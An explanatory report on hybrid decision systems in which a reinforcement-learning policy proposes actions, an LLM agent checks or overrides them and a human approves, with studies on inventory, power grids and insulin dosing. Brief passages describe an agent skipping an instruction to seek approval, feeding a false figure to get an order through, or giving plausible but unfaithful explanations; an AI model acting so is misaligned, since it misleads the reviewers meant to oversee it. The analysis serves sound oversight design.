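# Combining reinforcement learning policies with language-model agents for decisions that need human approval

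## What the three parts are and why they are combined

Organisations repeatedly make numerical decisions, such as how much stock to order, which power station to turn down, or which train to hold at a junction. Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make such decisions by trial and error, usually in a simulator. The training produces a *policy*, a rule that maps the current situation to an action. The policy works on numbers and cannot read documents, but large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots, can read emails and reports and write prose. Some decision systems now combine the two and require human approval. The policy proposes an action, an LLM agent explains and checks the proposal, and a *reviewer*, someone with the authority to approve, change or reject it, decides whether it takes effect.

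Few studies examine all three parts together. The most complete, a 2026 inventory experiment, used a classical ordering rule instead of a learned policy. In this report, *optimiser* therefore means any numerical method that proposes actions, learned or not.

### A lost shipment

Take an invented warehouse with a stock target of 1,500 units of one product. It has 300 units on hand, and its records show another 800 in transit from the supplier. The policy orders the difference:

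1,500 − 300 − 800 = 400 units

That morning the supplier emails to say that the 800 units are lost. Nobody has corrected the records yet, and the policy has no input for emails. This is an *exception*, a situation that the optimiser's model does not represent. With the shipment gone, the right order is 1,500 − 300 = 1,200 units. At $20 a unit that costs $24,000, and the company's software needs a manager's approval for any order over $10,000.

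The wrong order costs $8,000, which is below the spending limit, so it would go out without anyone looking at it and leave the warehouse 800 units short. Only the corrected order is large enough to go to the manager. The limit protects the company against expensive orders, but not against mistaken orders that fall below it.

The manager's approval is also a real decision, because the supplier may be wrong. If the 800 units do arrive, an order of 1,200 leaves the warehouse 800 units over its target (ignoring sales in the meantime).

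### Policies and value functions

In reinforcement learning, the *state* is the description of the situation that the program receives, which for the warehouse is the pair of numbers 300 and 800. An *action* is anything the program may do, such as ordering some whole number of units. After each action, the program receives a *reward*, a number that scores the immediate result. For the warehouse, the reward might be the profit on the week's sales, minus storage costs and a penalty for customers who found the shelf empty. The policy, usually written π, turns the state into an action, so π(300, 800) = 400. This invented policy follows a formula simple enough to check by hand, but a real one might be a neural network with dozens of inputs and no formula that a person could read.

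The immediate reward is a poor guide on its own, since an order costs money today and earns it back weeks later. A *value function* deals with this by estimating the total reward still to come from a given state s, provided the program keeps following the policy:

V(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over everything random, such as demand and delays. A good policy picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. These estimates depend on the simulator or records they come from. If shipments never vanish in the simulator, then V(300, 800) is the value of a warehouse that is about to receive 800 units, and further training in that simulator won't change it.

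Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, which causes some confusion. In that setting, the state is the text so far, the action is the next piece of text, and the reward is a score for the finished answer, which may come from a model of human preferences or from a program that checks the result. The training changes the language model, which researchers who do this work call "the policy". The warehouse policy is a separate program that outputs a quantity and can run just as well without a language model. When a manager rejects an order, the rejection doesn't train either one unless someone collects the rejections and uses them for training.

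### Agents, tools and gates

A language model on its own only produces text. An *LLM agent* is a language model inside a program that gives it tools, such as a search of the stock database, a calculator, the optimiser, or a function that places orders. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and input values in a fixed format. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This repeats until the model writes a final answer.

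The program that carries out the agent's requests can also hold them back, which is how an *approval gate* works. When the agent asks to order 1,200 units, the program stores this *proposal* with its exact quantity, stops, and places the order only after the proposal is accepted. The manager can accept it, or a constraint checker or simulator can, which is called an *automated approval*. Instructing the agent to ask before it buys anything is a much weaker safeguard, because the model may not follow the instruction, and the program would then place the order without approval.

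At the gate, *escalation* means sending a proposal to the manager when the program could have executed or blocked it automatically. An *override* replaces one action with another, and it matters who makes it. The agent overrides the policy when it changes 400 to 1,200, and the manager overrides the agent by cutting the 1,200 to 1,000. The program also needs a *fallback action* in case no valid approval arrives in time, for example because the manager is at lunch.

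### What each part lacks

The policy's main weakness is its fixed list of inputs. If shipments are lost every month, the right fix is probably to add an input for lost shipments and retrain the policy. This works less well for strikes, recalls, flooded roads and other events nobody thought to list, because a policy learns very little from events that rarely occur in its training data. The policy also can't explain its output to a manager in terms of suppliers and customers. It can only output 400, and perhaps the estimated values of 300 and 500 for comparison.

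An LLM agent can read the supplier's email and connect it with the 800 units in the records, but it is weaker at arithmetic. A language model produces numbers the same way it produces words, by generating likely text, so its answer is not guaranteed to be correct, and two runs on the same input can give different quantities. Newer models are far better at arithmetic than those of a few years ago, and all of them can work out 1,500 − 300, but they are less reliable when calculating orders for two hundred products that share lorry space and have uncertain demand. Even when the agent gets the quantities right, the reviewer cannot tell that from a fluent explanation. The agent can call a calculator or the optimiser, which is a large part of the case for keeping a separate numerical method in the system.

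People can do some of both, but they are slow and there are few of them. The clearest descriptions come from power grids, where control-room operators keep electricity lines within their limits. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (Marot, Rozier and colleagues, 2020) describes highly trained engineers who watch dozens of screens, look for remedies mostly by hand and from experience, and test each idea in a simulation tool. Learning a different part of the system can take an operator months, so a company cannot quickly fix a shortage by hiring.

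*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) turned this scarcity into a rule of a competition. Entrants submitted agents that ran a simulated grid and could raise an alarm to a human operator when they were likely to fail. Each alarm used one unit of an "attention budget" that held at most three units and refilled at 1.5 units a day, so an agent that had used up its budget had to wait about sixteen hours before it could raise another. The ideal alarm came 35 minutes before a failure. An alarm in the last ten minutes earned nothing, on the grounds that an operator would no longer have time to study the problem. The organisers assumed these figures and did not measure them on operators, but it seems hard to dispute that operators need time to think and that every alarm takes some of their attention.

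### The power-grid assistant of 2023

*Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (Fuxjäger, Kozak and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that predates the current interest in LLM agents and has a learned policy and a reviewer but no language model. The team built it at enliteAI, a company in Vienna, as a prototype on a simulated grid of 118 substations and 186 lines.

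The problem was congestion, which occurs when a line carries more power than it safely can. Operators mainly relieve it either by telling power stations to change their output (redispatching), which is expensive, or by changing how lines connect at substations (a topology change), which reroutes power at little cost. Good topology changes are hard to find because there are so many possible combinations. The team used a modified version of AlphaZero, a method known for learning chess and Go by self-play, to train a policy to find them, with a reward that penalised overloaded lines. A conventional optimiser handled the redispatching.

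The team had originally trained the policy to run the grid without people. For the assistant they placed it in a loop with an operator:

1. A monitoring program watches the grid for trouble, such as a line that will soon pass its limit.
2. When it finds some, the policy guides a search through possible actions and sequences of actions.
3. The operator receives a ranked list of the best candidates, with their projected effect on the grid and a check of whether the grid would survive the loss of a further component.
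4. The operator can test candidates in a simulation and then confirms one.
5. The software applies that action, and the monitoring program takes in the new state.

The suggestions appeared in under three seconds. Operators can have several hours for a remedy, or only a few minutes after an equipment failure, so nearly all of that time was left for their own evaluation. Fuxjäger and colleagues deliberately left the final decision to the operator to preserve human control and accountability.

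They measured only the optimiser. In a day-ahead planning test, they ran it on simulated days with congestion and varied the setting that controls the preference between topology changes and redispatching. Each figure below is given as a percentage of a reference case. Congestion is compared with doing nothing, switching with using topology changes alone, and redispatched energy with using redispatching alone.

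| Setting | Congestion left | Switching operations | Energy redispatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redispatching only | 0.68% | 0% | 100% |
| Equal preference | 0.39% | 56.59% | 20.38% |
| Topology changes only | 5.20% | 100% | 0% |

The mixed setting removed more congestion than either remedy alone and needed about a fifth of the redispatching. These are good results for a simulated grid, and the team expected smaller savings on a real one. They reported no trial with operators using the assistant, so the paper shows that such a loop can run, but not whether operators choose well from the list or would have done better without it.

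The team tested what happens when the fixed inputs are wrong by running topology plans made for one forecast on days with different wind, for instance with 10% more or less wind power everywhere, or 25% more in the east and 25% less in the west. Over three quarters of the actions still reduced congestion, but a small share did much worse than doing nothing, with overflows that the team called "potentially disastrous". A ranking based only on the original forecast would not show an operator which suggestions carried this risk, and the team was considering a more elaborate sensitivity check for the assistant. Even with that check, the operator would have to supply any information missing from the grid's data, such as a phone call about a crew working in a substation. An LLM agent could plausibly help with that, though the 2023 work did not test this.

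Grid operators have since put a related tool to real use. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes GridOptions, which recommends ways to prevent congestion over the next 24 hours in the control room of a transmission system operator, a company that runs a high-voltage network. The paper calls it the first AI-based decision-support tool in such a control room in one passage and "one of the first" in another; the second claim is safer. GridOptions uses an optimisation method to find a set of plans that score well on several objectives and differ from each other. Operators see each plan's advantages and disadvantages, then choose one and carry it out. The hope is that comparing options makes people less likely to approve or dismiss a recommendation without proper consideration than if they could only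 accept or reject a single proposal.

The description of GridOptions mentions no language model, and its optimiser is not a reinforcement learning policy. It was a standalone tool with a simple interface, and operators could not enter their own plans to compare with its suggestions. Leyli-abadi and colleagues think control rooms have only begun to deploy such tools.

### Where the duty to involve a person comes from

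The warehouse manager is involved because of a company rule. Firms commonly set spending limits by rank, and they can easily apply a junior buyer's limit to software. The company can change or remove that limit. Professional licensing rules are harder to change. In many countries, only a doctor or another authorised prescriber may prescribe certain medicines, and only a licensed engineer may certify certain designs. Software can prepare the prescription or drawing, but the licence holder signs it and is responsible for it.

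Legislation on AI adds a third kind of duty. The best-known example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system in a safe state, and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

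Article 14 requires prior human confirmation only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it (with an exception for some police and border uses). For other high-risk systems, oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. An approval gate is one way to provide this oversight. A system that acts immediately while a trained person watches and can intervene may also comply, depending on how much harm a single action can do before the person reacts.

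Whether Article 14 covers a system depends on its use. Ordering stock for an ordinary warehouse is not among the listed high-risk uses. Managing an electricity grid might be, because the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page includes AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", narrowed "safety component" to mean a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Software that only optimises performance has no safety function under the first test. A congestion assistant could be argued either way, because its maker might present it as a way to save redispatching costs, but it also works to prevent overloads that can lead to a blackout.

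The Omnibus also delayed Article 14, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by the EU product-safety laws in Annex I. The EU justified the delay by saying that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether retraining a policy on new data would count as a significant design change, and the answer could determine whether Article 14 ever applies to a private grid company's older assistant.

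## How the decision is divided between optimiser and language model

In the lost-shipment example, the policy orders 400 units when the warehouse needs 1,200. The system's designer can have the LLM agent replace the 400 with its own number, or have it correct the record of goods in transit and let the policy recalculate. Both methods give 1,200 here, but they fail in different circumstances. Researchers have also tried three other ways of dividing the work.

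| Arrangement | What goes in | What comes out | Last word before approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | The optimiser's proposal, plus records and text | The same action or a replacement | LLM agent |
| Estimation | Estimates or goals from the LLM agent | An action that the optimiser calculates | Optimiser |
| Rule selection | Candidate rules from the LLM agent | An action based on the rule that a learned policy picks | LLM agent, guided by the chosen rule |
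| Blending | One number from each | A weighted average | A fixed formula |
| Training only | The language model's scores of the policy's behaviour | A trained policy that runs without the language model | Policy |

The last column matters for approval because only the reviewer or a checking program can catch any error introduced by the component that decides last.

### Overriding the answer or correcting the inputs

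In the override arrangement, the LLM agent receives the policy's proposed order of 400 together with the supplier's email, and sends the manager an order of 1,200 instead. The agent can respond to anything it can read, including information the policy has no input for. But it also calculates the final quantity, and nothing stops it from replacing a good order with a worse one.

In the estimation arrangement, the agent changes the in-transit figure from 800 to 0, and the policy works out 1,500 − 300 − 0 = 1,200. This leaves the arithmetic to the policy, which is good at it, but the agent can only pass on information that the policy has an input for. If the email reported that a burst pipe had closed half the storage hall, the agent could not pass this on, because the warehouse policy has no input for storage space. The agent could still make the policy order less by overstating the in-transit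 stock, but then the manager would be approving an order based on a false figure.

Duan, Hu and Jiang (2026), in *Ask, Clarify, Optimize*, built a system for small businesses whose owners have never written down the numbers that an inventory formula needs. One LLM agent questions the owner and fills in a table with entries such as storage cost, the penalty for running out, and *lead time*, the delay between placing an order and receiving it. The finished table goes to an optimiser, which can be a classical formula or a learned policy, and another LLM agent explains the result to the owner. In the tests, a language model trained on hundreds of real conversations played the owners. Costs were 32.1% lower than when GPT-4o both questioned the owner and chose the orders, and the advantage grew with longer lead times.

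The team then gave GPT-4o the true values for the table, and its orders did not measurably improve, so the weak point was apparently its calculation, not its questioning. Duan and colleagues conclude that better prompts cannot close the gap, which seems too strong a claim from tests of one older model. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, found that replacing GPT-4o mini with the newer GPT-5 mini cut costs by 70% in a simulated supply chain. The 32.1% figure was measured on GPT-4o and could be much smaller for a current model.

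An LLM agent can also give the optimiser a goal. *Hybrid LLM-Augmented RL Agents for Complex Sequential Decision Tasks* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) describes a design in which the language model breaks a task into subgoals, such as fetching a key before opening a door. The policy then chooses each action, π(s, g), from the current state s and subgoal g. The paper presents the numbers in its results table as "realistic values inspired by benchmarks", so it is useful only as a description of the design.

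### The InventoryBench comparison

The best evidence on override and estimation comes from *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, in which Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared both approaches with an optimiser alone and an LLM alone. They built InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 simulated ordering problems, each covering one product over a series of periods. The ordering method starts with no stock and is given five past demand figures, the profit on each unit sold, the cost of storing a unit for one period, and the promised lead time. Customers don't come back later for an out-of-stock item, so those sales are lost.

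In 720 of the problems, demand is synthetic and follows one of ten patterns, such as a steady level, a sudden jump or a gradual trend. The other 600 use real sales of 200 products from the clothing chain H&M. Depending on the setting, deliveries arrive immediately, after four periods, or at random. In the random setting, an order is equally likely to take one, two or three periods or never to arrive.

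Baek and colleagues used a classical ordering rule as the optimiser and left combining LLMs with reinforcement learning to future work. The rule sets a stock target from the average and spread of all past demand, subtracts the stock the business already has or expects, and caps the result to prevent erratic orders.

The LLM received a fresh prompt in every period, with the current stock, the demand history and any short notes it had written earlier, for instance that deliveries were taking three periods instead of the promised one. In the override arrangement, the prompt also gave the rule's recommendation and listed its assumptions that demand is stable, deliveries arrive when promised and no order gets lost. The list helped considerably, because the LLM could use it to judge when to distrust the rule. Such a list would be much harder to write for a neural network.

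Each method's score is its profit divided by the profit from selling every unit that customers wanted without ever storing any. A score of 1 is out of reach in practice, and any overall loss counts as 0. The main results are for Gemini 3 Flash:

| Method | Immediate or fixed delivery | Random delivery, some orders lost | All 1,320 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering rule alone | 0.590 | 0.154 | 0.445 |
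| LLM alone | 0.565 | 0.353 | 0.494 |
| Rule proposes, LLM may override | 0.614 | 0.385 | 0.538 |
| LLM estimates, rule calculates | 0.631 | 0.218 | 0.501 |

(The first column of scores is an average calculated from the paper's separate figures for synthetic and real demand.)

Override scored highest overall, 21% above the ordering rule alone, and its lead over the LLM alone is larger than the margins of error. There is weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim that both combinations beat either the ordering rule or the LLM alone. Estimation scored 0.501 overall and the LLM alone scored 0.494, a difference smaller than the margins of error of almost ±0.02. The paper's breakdowns also average to about 0.493 for estimation, slightly below the LLM alone.

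No reviewer took part in this half of the study. Baek and colleagues later tested the override arrangement with students, who made the final decision on each order.

### Why lost orders reverse the ranking

Estimation scored highest when delivery was immediate or took a fixed time. With immediate delivery, the rule's calculation is close to perfect if the demand forecast is right, so an LLM can only help by improving the forecast. With a four-period delay, the right order quantity also depends on the total still on its way. The LLM alone scored much lower in that setting because it sometimes failed to account for those earlier orders.

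The LLM's forecasts helped most when demand moved steadily in one direction. Using the LLM's estimates in the rule raised the score from 0.626 to 0.791 on rising trends and from 0.521 to 0.657 on falling trends. On the H&M products, the score rose from 0.486 to 0.537, since an LLM can infer a summer peak from a description such as "swimwear". When demand only fluctuated around a constant level, the rule alone was best at 0.802, while the LLM alone scored 0.653, partly because it mistook random fluctuations for real changes.

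Some of this gain arises because the comparison is with a simple rule, which gives old demand figures the same weight as recent ones and so is slow to follow any trend. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a statistician could add methods for detecting trends and sudden changes. They kept the rule simple because no single method covers every pattern, and they wanted to see whether an LLM could detect these changes instead. The LLM might have less to correct if it worked with a well-trained policy that included recent demand among its inputs.

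Random delivery reversed the ranking, with override at 0.385 and estimation at 0.218. The ordering rule assumes a fixed lead time and cannot detect a lost order. In the warehouse example, if the lost 800 units stay in the records, the policy subtracts them again every week and orders as if its target were 700 instead of 1,500. If a later order of 400 is also lost, the effective target falls to 300. When a quarter of all orders are lost, a rule like this soon orders almost nothing.

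Better demand estimates don't fix that, because the rule still makes the final subtraction. An LLM that makes the final decision can treat a long-overdue order as lost and order again. However, the result probably depends on which inputs the LLM may change. In the warehouse, an agent allowed to set the in-transit figure to zero would get the right order from the policy. Estimation suits problems where the optimiser's model is sound and only its inputs are wrong, while override is better when the model leaves something out. Designers often can't tell in advance which kind of problem the next exception will be.

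### Why more LLM influence weakens the response to costs

An ordering method should also account for the costs of shortages and leftovers. In inventory theory, the *critical fractile* relates these costs as ρ = p / (p + h), where p is the profit on a unit and h is the cost of storing it for a period. If a unit earns $4 and costs $1 to store, ρ is 0.8. In the simplest textbook case, the business should hold enough stock to meet all demand in 80% of periods.

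The textbook formula sets the stock target at average demand plus a multiple of its standard deviation, and ρ determines the multiple. If demand is normally distributed with an average of 100 units and a standard deviation of 20, the target is 100 units when ρ is 0.50, about 117 when it is 0.80, and about 133 when it is 0.95. A change in price or storage cost changes ρ, which automatically changes the order.

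Baek and colleagues measured this response by counting how often each method had stock left over at the end of a period. The share should rise with ρ:

| Method | ρ = 0.50 | ρ = 0.80 | ρ = 0.95 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering rule alone | 0.470 | 0.527 | 0.597 | 0.127 |
| LLM estimates, rule calculates | 0.586 | 0.643 | 0.691 | 0.105 |
| Rule proposes, LLM may override | 0.672 | 0.712 | 0.741 | 0.069 |
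| LLM alone | 0.736 | 0.752 | 0.764 | 0.028 |

Delivery delays prevent any method from matching ρ exactly, so the methods can be compared fairly only by the size of the rise. The LLM alone hardly responded to ρ. It had stock left over in about three quarters of periods, whether storage costs were high or low. Its prompt contained the same profit and storage cost that the rule used, but no formula tied its order to them. In the estimation arrangement, the rule applied ρ after the LLM had finished, which preserved most of the response. In the override arrangement, the LLM started from an order that already reflected ρ and then adjusted it towards its usual overstocking, which removed almost half of the response.

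The arrangement with the best overall score was the second-worst at adjusting orders to changes in cost. If a manager raised the storage cost in the system to reduce stock, the rule would order less, but the LLM could add back part of the reduction. Each increase might look reasonable on its own, and the pattern would show up only in a comparison of many orders from before and after the cost change.

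### A learned policy that chooses among written rules

Tec, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning*, had the language model and the policy exchange written rules instead of numbers. They tested the method in simulations of two problems, when to issue a limited number of heat warnings over a season and which patients should wear scarce monitoring devices. Each decision takes three steps:

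1. The LLM reads a description of the situation and writes five candidate rules. One example says to issue a warning above a heat index of 105°F if at least three warnings remain. The LLM adds why the rule applies, in this case because four warnings remain and the index is 107°F.
2. Another program converts each rule into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A small neural network compares these lists with the numerical state, gives each rule a probability, and draws one accordingly.
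3. The LLM turns the chosen rule into an action and writes an explanation.

Reinforcement learning trains only the small network. The reward combines the result in the simulation, such as fewer hospital admissions, with a score for the rule. The LLM produces that score by answering three yes-or-no questions: whether the rule is enough to predict the best action, whether it gives enough detail about why it applies now, and whether it fits the action taken. The LLM answered yes to the last question at every step, so that question did not help distinguish good rules from bad ones.

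In the warehouse, the candidate rules might include "reorder lost goods as soon as the supplier reports the loss" and "wait a day for confirmation". The network's state is numerical, so it would get information from the email only through the wording of these rules. If no shipment had disappeared in training, the network would have little basis for choosing between the rules.

With GPT-4o mini as the language model and 2,000 training steps, rule selection beat an LLM that reasoned step by step without training. It also beat a numerical policy trained for the same number of steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The comparison with PPO is less meaningful because simulator steps take little compute for a numerical policy. When Tec and colleagues gave PPO 100,000 steps, it did better than rule selection in both versions of the device problem, but not on heat warnings. The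 LLM's rules performed worse without the trained network, so the policy did contribute to the results.

The method appeals to a reviewer because the chosen rule is an input to the action, whereas an LLM can explain a finished action without access to what produced it. Participants in a 40-person survey preferred this method's explanations to those of the step-by-step LLM in both problems. Their preference doesn't establish that the explanations were accurate, and the text of the rule doesn't show why the network picked it over the other four.

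### Averaging two insulin doses

When the optimiser and the language model each produce a number, a formula can average the two. *Bridging Clinical Knowledge and Reinforcement Learning in Automated Insulin Delivery* (Lops, Ramdan and colleagues, presented at a control-engineering conference in July 2026) describes such a system. It sets the rate of an insulin pump for simulated adults with type 1 diabetes. The controller makes a decision every three minutes, or 480 a day, so no person could approve each one.

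A policy trained with PPO proposes a rate from the current glucose level, its recent trend, the insulin still active in the body and the time. A small language model, Falcon-RW-1B, proposes another from the glucose level, the time and any announced meal. The policy's output is a probability distribution over rates, and the system treats a wide distribution as a sign of uncertainty. With σ for the width of the distribution (its standard deviation), the blending formula is:

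- If σ is at most 0.01 and the two proposals differ by less than 0.01 units a minute, use the policy's rate.
- If σ is at least 0.05, use 40% of the policy's rate plus 60% of the language model's.
- In all other cases, use the plain average.

In an invented case, glucose is 145 mg/dL and the pump is running at 0.05 units a minute. The policy proposes staying at 0.05, but with a wide distribution. The language model recommends 2.3 units over 15 minutes, or about 0.153 a minute. The blended rate is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.153 ≈ 0.11 units a minute.

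A safety program then makes a final automated check and can change the dose before the pump delivers it. It stops the insulin when glucose is below 90 mg/dL, allows very little between 90 and 110, and limits each change to 0.03 units a minute, so in this case the pump rate would rise only to 0.08.

Lops and colleagues' formula gives a confident policy less control than their description of it as mainly in charge implies. A confident policy that disagrees with the language model gets only half the weight, and it acts alone only when the two agree. The width of the distribution is also a doubtful measure of whether a policy is right, as the team partly acknowledges, because a policy can be very consistent in a situation that never came up in training.

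The team tested ten simulated adults over 20 days each. A conventional controller, with the simulator's default settings, served as a further baseline:

| Controller | Time in target range | Time too low | Time too high | Insulin per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 59.2% | 22.7% | 18.3% | 20.7 units |
| Policy with safety program | 71.8% | 5.3% | 25.5% | 49.6 units |
| Policy blended with language model | 86.0% | 2.4% | 10.6% | 56.9 units |

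Blending improved the average results but did not help every simulated patient. One spent 0.3% of the time with low glucose under the policy alone and 11.3% under the blend. Another's time in range fell from 94.4% to 77.0%. The blend also delivered more insulin on average, which the team thinks may explain part of the improvement.

Language probably had little to do with the result. The team trained the language model on synthetic examples, and calculated the recommended dose in each one as 0.05 × (glucose − 100) plus random noise, with negative doses set to zero. This formula does not include the announced meal. At best, the model learned to reproduce a formula that one line of code could calculate, and the team did not test blending the policy with the formula itself. The policy had also trained on only sixteen simulated days, so blending it with almost any sensible second recommendation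 might have helped.

Blending also causes a problem when a person has to approve the action. Neither the policy nor the language model proposed 0.11 units a minute, so neither one's reasons explain it. Many actions, such as opening or closing a power line, can't be averaged. Orders of 400 and 1,200 units can be, but the result, 800, would be wrong whether or not the supplier's email was correct.

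### Using the language model only in training

A language model can also influence a policy during training and play no part when the policy acts. In *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration*, Tu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used one to help train a policy for power stations. The policy sets each generator's output and voltage hour by hour, and should meet demand cheaply while staying within the grid's physical limits. Operators also express preferences in words, and these are hard to turn into formulas, particularly when the right judgment depends on several limits at once.

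During training, the language model (DeepSeek-V3.2) periodically reads the state, the policy's action and its outcome, and gives the action a score based on these written preferences. The policy then learns from a combined reward:

r = β × r_env + α × Φ

Here r_env is the ordinary reward, which falls as generating costs and limit violations rise. Φ is the language score, and the weights β and α set how much each counts. The most recent score is used until the next one arrives, so one bad score affects many training steps.

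An expert checks the scores when something looks wrong, for instance after severe violations or when a score doesn't match the physical outcome. The expert can correct the score or rewrite the instructions for later scoring. The team shows one kind of error in which the language model underestimated how serious a heavy overload was. Repeated scores like that would teach the policy to tolerate heavy overloads.

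The team compared three versions on two standard test grids, with 30 and 118 *buses* (connection points). The violation rate is the share of limits that the policy broke in each hour:

| Training | Cost, 30 buses | Violations, 30 buses | Cost, 118 buses | Violations, 118 buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward only | 577 | 7.41% | 212,000 | 9.61% |
| With language scores | 555 | 4.26% | 142,000 | 9.33% |
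| With scores and expert corrections | 613 | 2.53% | 178,000 | 8.29% |

On the small grid, the language scores cut violations considerably and the expert's corrections cut them further. On the large grid, the language scores alone barely changed the violation rate, and the corrections lowered it by about one percentage point, less than the variation between test days. The corrections also raised operating costs compared with language scores alone, by about 10% on the small grid and 25% on the large one. Tu and colleagues trained each version from a single random starting point and tested it on ten simulated days, so another training run could produce a different ranking.

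The finished policy is fast and runs without a language model, which suits a control room that has minutes to act. But the expert in this study approved only the scores used in training, not the policy's actions. The policy still breaks 8% of its limits, so its actions need a separate check before they take effect. Training with language scores can improve how a policy uses the information it has, but the policy would still miss anything outside its inputs, such as the supplier's email.

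### The case for training the language model itself

All five arrangements keep a numerical method because language models calculate unreliably. If training can fix that, a single model could read the email and work out the order without passing information between two systems. The InventoryBench results show that this transfer is a weakness, since the ordering rule couldn't detect lost orders and the LLM's overrides made the orders less responsive to costs.

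Long and colleagues tested this kind of training in the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next business up the chain. They pay for stored goods and for unfilled orders. Deliveries take time, only the retailer sees what customers buy, and small changes in demand tend to grow into large swings at the factory. In this version, a language model played each role.

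Untrained models were erratic. Qwen-3 4B, a small model that anyone can download and retrain, had the lowest costs of those tested, but its total varied widely over 30 identical games. Taking the most common of 10 or even 100 answers to each decision didn't help. The authors concluded that the model lacked a stable way of ordering, a fault that repeats across answers and so doesn't average out.

They then trained the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that needs no value function. The model plays a group of games, and the program compares each result with the group's average:

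advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If four games cost 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200, the average is 1,050 and the standard deviation is about 112. The lowest-cost game therefore gets an advantage of about +1.3, and training makes the decisions taken in that game more likely. The version that worked best made this comparison separately for each role and week, and counted only the costs from that week onwards.

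| Qwen-3 4B | Average cost | Variation between games | Worst of 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1,585 | 26% | 2,847 |
| Untrained, with a budget cap | about 1,240 | 12% | about 1,570 |
| Trained | 952 | 13% | 1,353 |

Training cut the average cost by 40% and the worst result by more than half. This is much better than the slow improvement Tec and colleagues saw in early 2025, when they trained a different small model by reinforcement learning. They trained for only 18 hours on one graphics processor, so their result is weak evidence of what longer training can do.

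The training also had to cover the whole supply chain. The successful version pooled the experience of all four roles in one shared model. Training a separate model for each role on that role's own costs gave worse results than no training. In a real supply chain, the four roles usually belong to different companies, which would have to share cost data or agree on a common model.

The budget cap is a simpler remedy, a fixed limit set outside the model. It limited each model's total spending to twice the total customer demand, which halved the variation without any training. This achieved as much consistency as training did, but at a higher average cost. A business doesn't know its total demand in advance, so a real cap would have to rely on a forecast.

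These results are a serious argument against assuming that language models can't learn numerical control, but a weaker one for removing the optimiser. Long and colleagues compared their trained model mainly with student teams and other language models, not with an ordering rule or a numerical policy. An ordering rule always gives the same order for the same inputs, so its results would not vary between identical games. Duan and colleagues also mention an earlier numerical reinforcement learning policy that learned to play this game. Without a comparison with such methods, 952 could be an excellent result or one that a simple formula would beat.

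The Beer Game also contains no emails, strikes or lost shipments. The trained model saw stock levels and orders, which a numerical policy handles well. To replace a hybrid, the model would still need to interpret a supplier's message after this training and connect it with the right order, and the experiment did not test whether it could. The training games varied customer demand, so the results also don't show how the model would respond to a change in storage costs, which an ordering rule takes as an input.

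For decisions that a person must approve, the hybrid has a more basic advantage: the manager can see that the policy proposed 400, that the agent changed it to 1,200, and that the difference is exactly the 800 units in the supplier's email. With a single trained model, the manager sees 1,200 and the model's own explanation. Keeping the optimiser is the better default for now, at least where its model fits the problem on ordinary days. Neither Baek and colleagues nor Long and colleagues ran a fair test, which would give a trained language model and a hybrid the same orders, including some with misleading or missing records. If the trained model did better, it could still replace the LLM agent in the override arrangement, and the manager would still see the policy's proposal alongside the changed order.

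## Explaining the policy's proposal in words

A manager who has to approve an order will want to know why the policy chose that quantity. The LLM agent writes the answer, but it did not make the choice. It can see the state, the proposed order and any documents, and its training text covered a great deal about how warehouses work. None of this shows how a neural network arrived at 400 units. The agent's explanation is therefore an inference about another program. (Rule selection, described above, partly avoids this, because the written rule helps to produce the action.)

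### Faithful and plausible explanations

A *faithful explanation* names the factors that actually determined the proposal. A *plausible* explanation is one that sounds right to the reader. Three invented explanations of the 400-unit order show that an explanation can have either quality without the other:

| Explanation | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Demand usually falls in autumn, so a small order avoids leftover stock. | Yes | No |
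| The target is 1,500 units, and the policy subtracted 300 on hand and 800 in transit. | Yes | Yes |
| The policy subtracted 800 units that the supplier has reported lost. | No | Yes |

The autumn explanation is unfaithful because the policy has no input for the season. A manager could easily accept it, since it is a sensible reason to order less. The explanation about lost units sounds wrong because it gives a bad reason for an order, but it would let the manager stop the mistake. An LLM agent told to justify an order will probably look for good reasons, so it should be told to give the factors behind the order instead.

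One way to check whether an explanation is faithful is to use a *counterfactual*, changing an input and running the policy again. Setting the in-transit figure to zero changes the warehouse order from π(300, 800) = 400 to π(300, 0) = 1,200, so the policy ordered 400 because it counted the 800 units in transit. This kind of test can't support the autumn explanation, because the season isn't an input to the policy.

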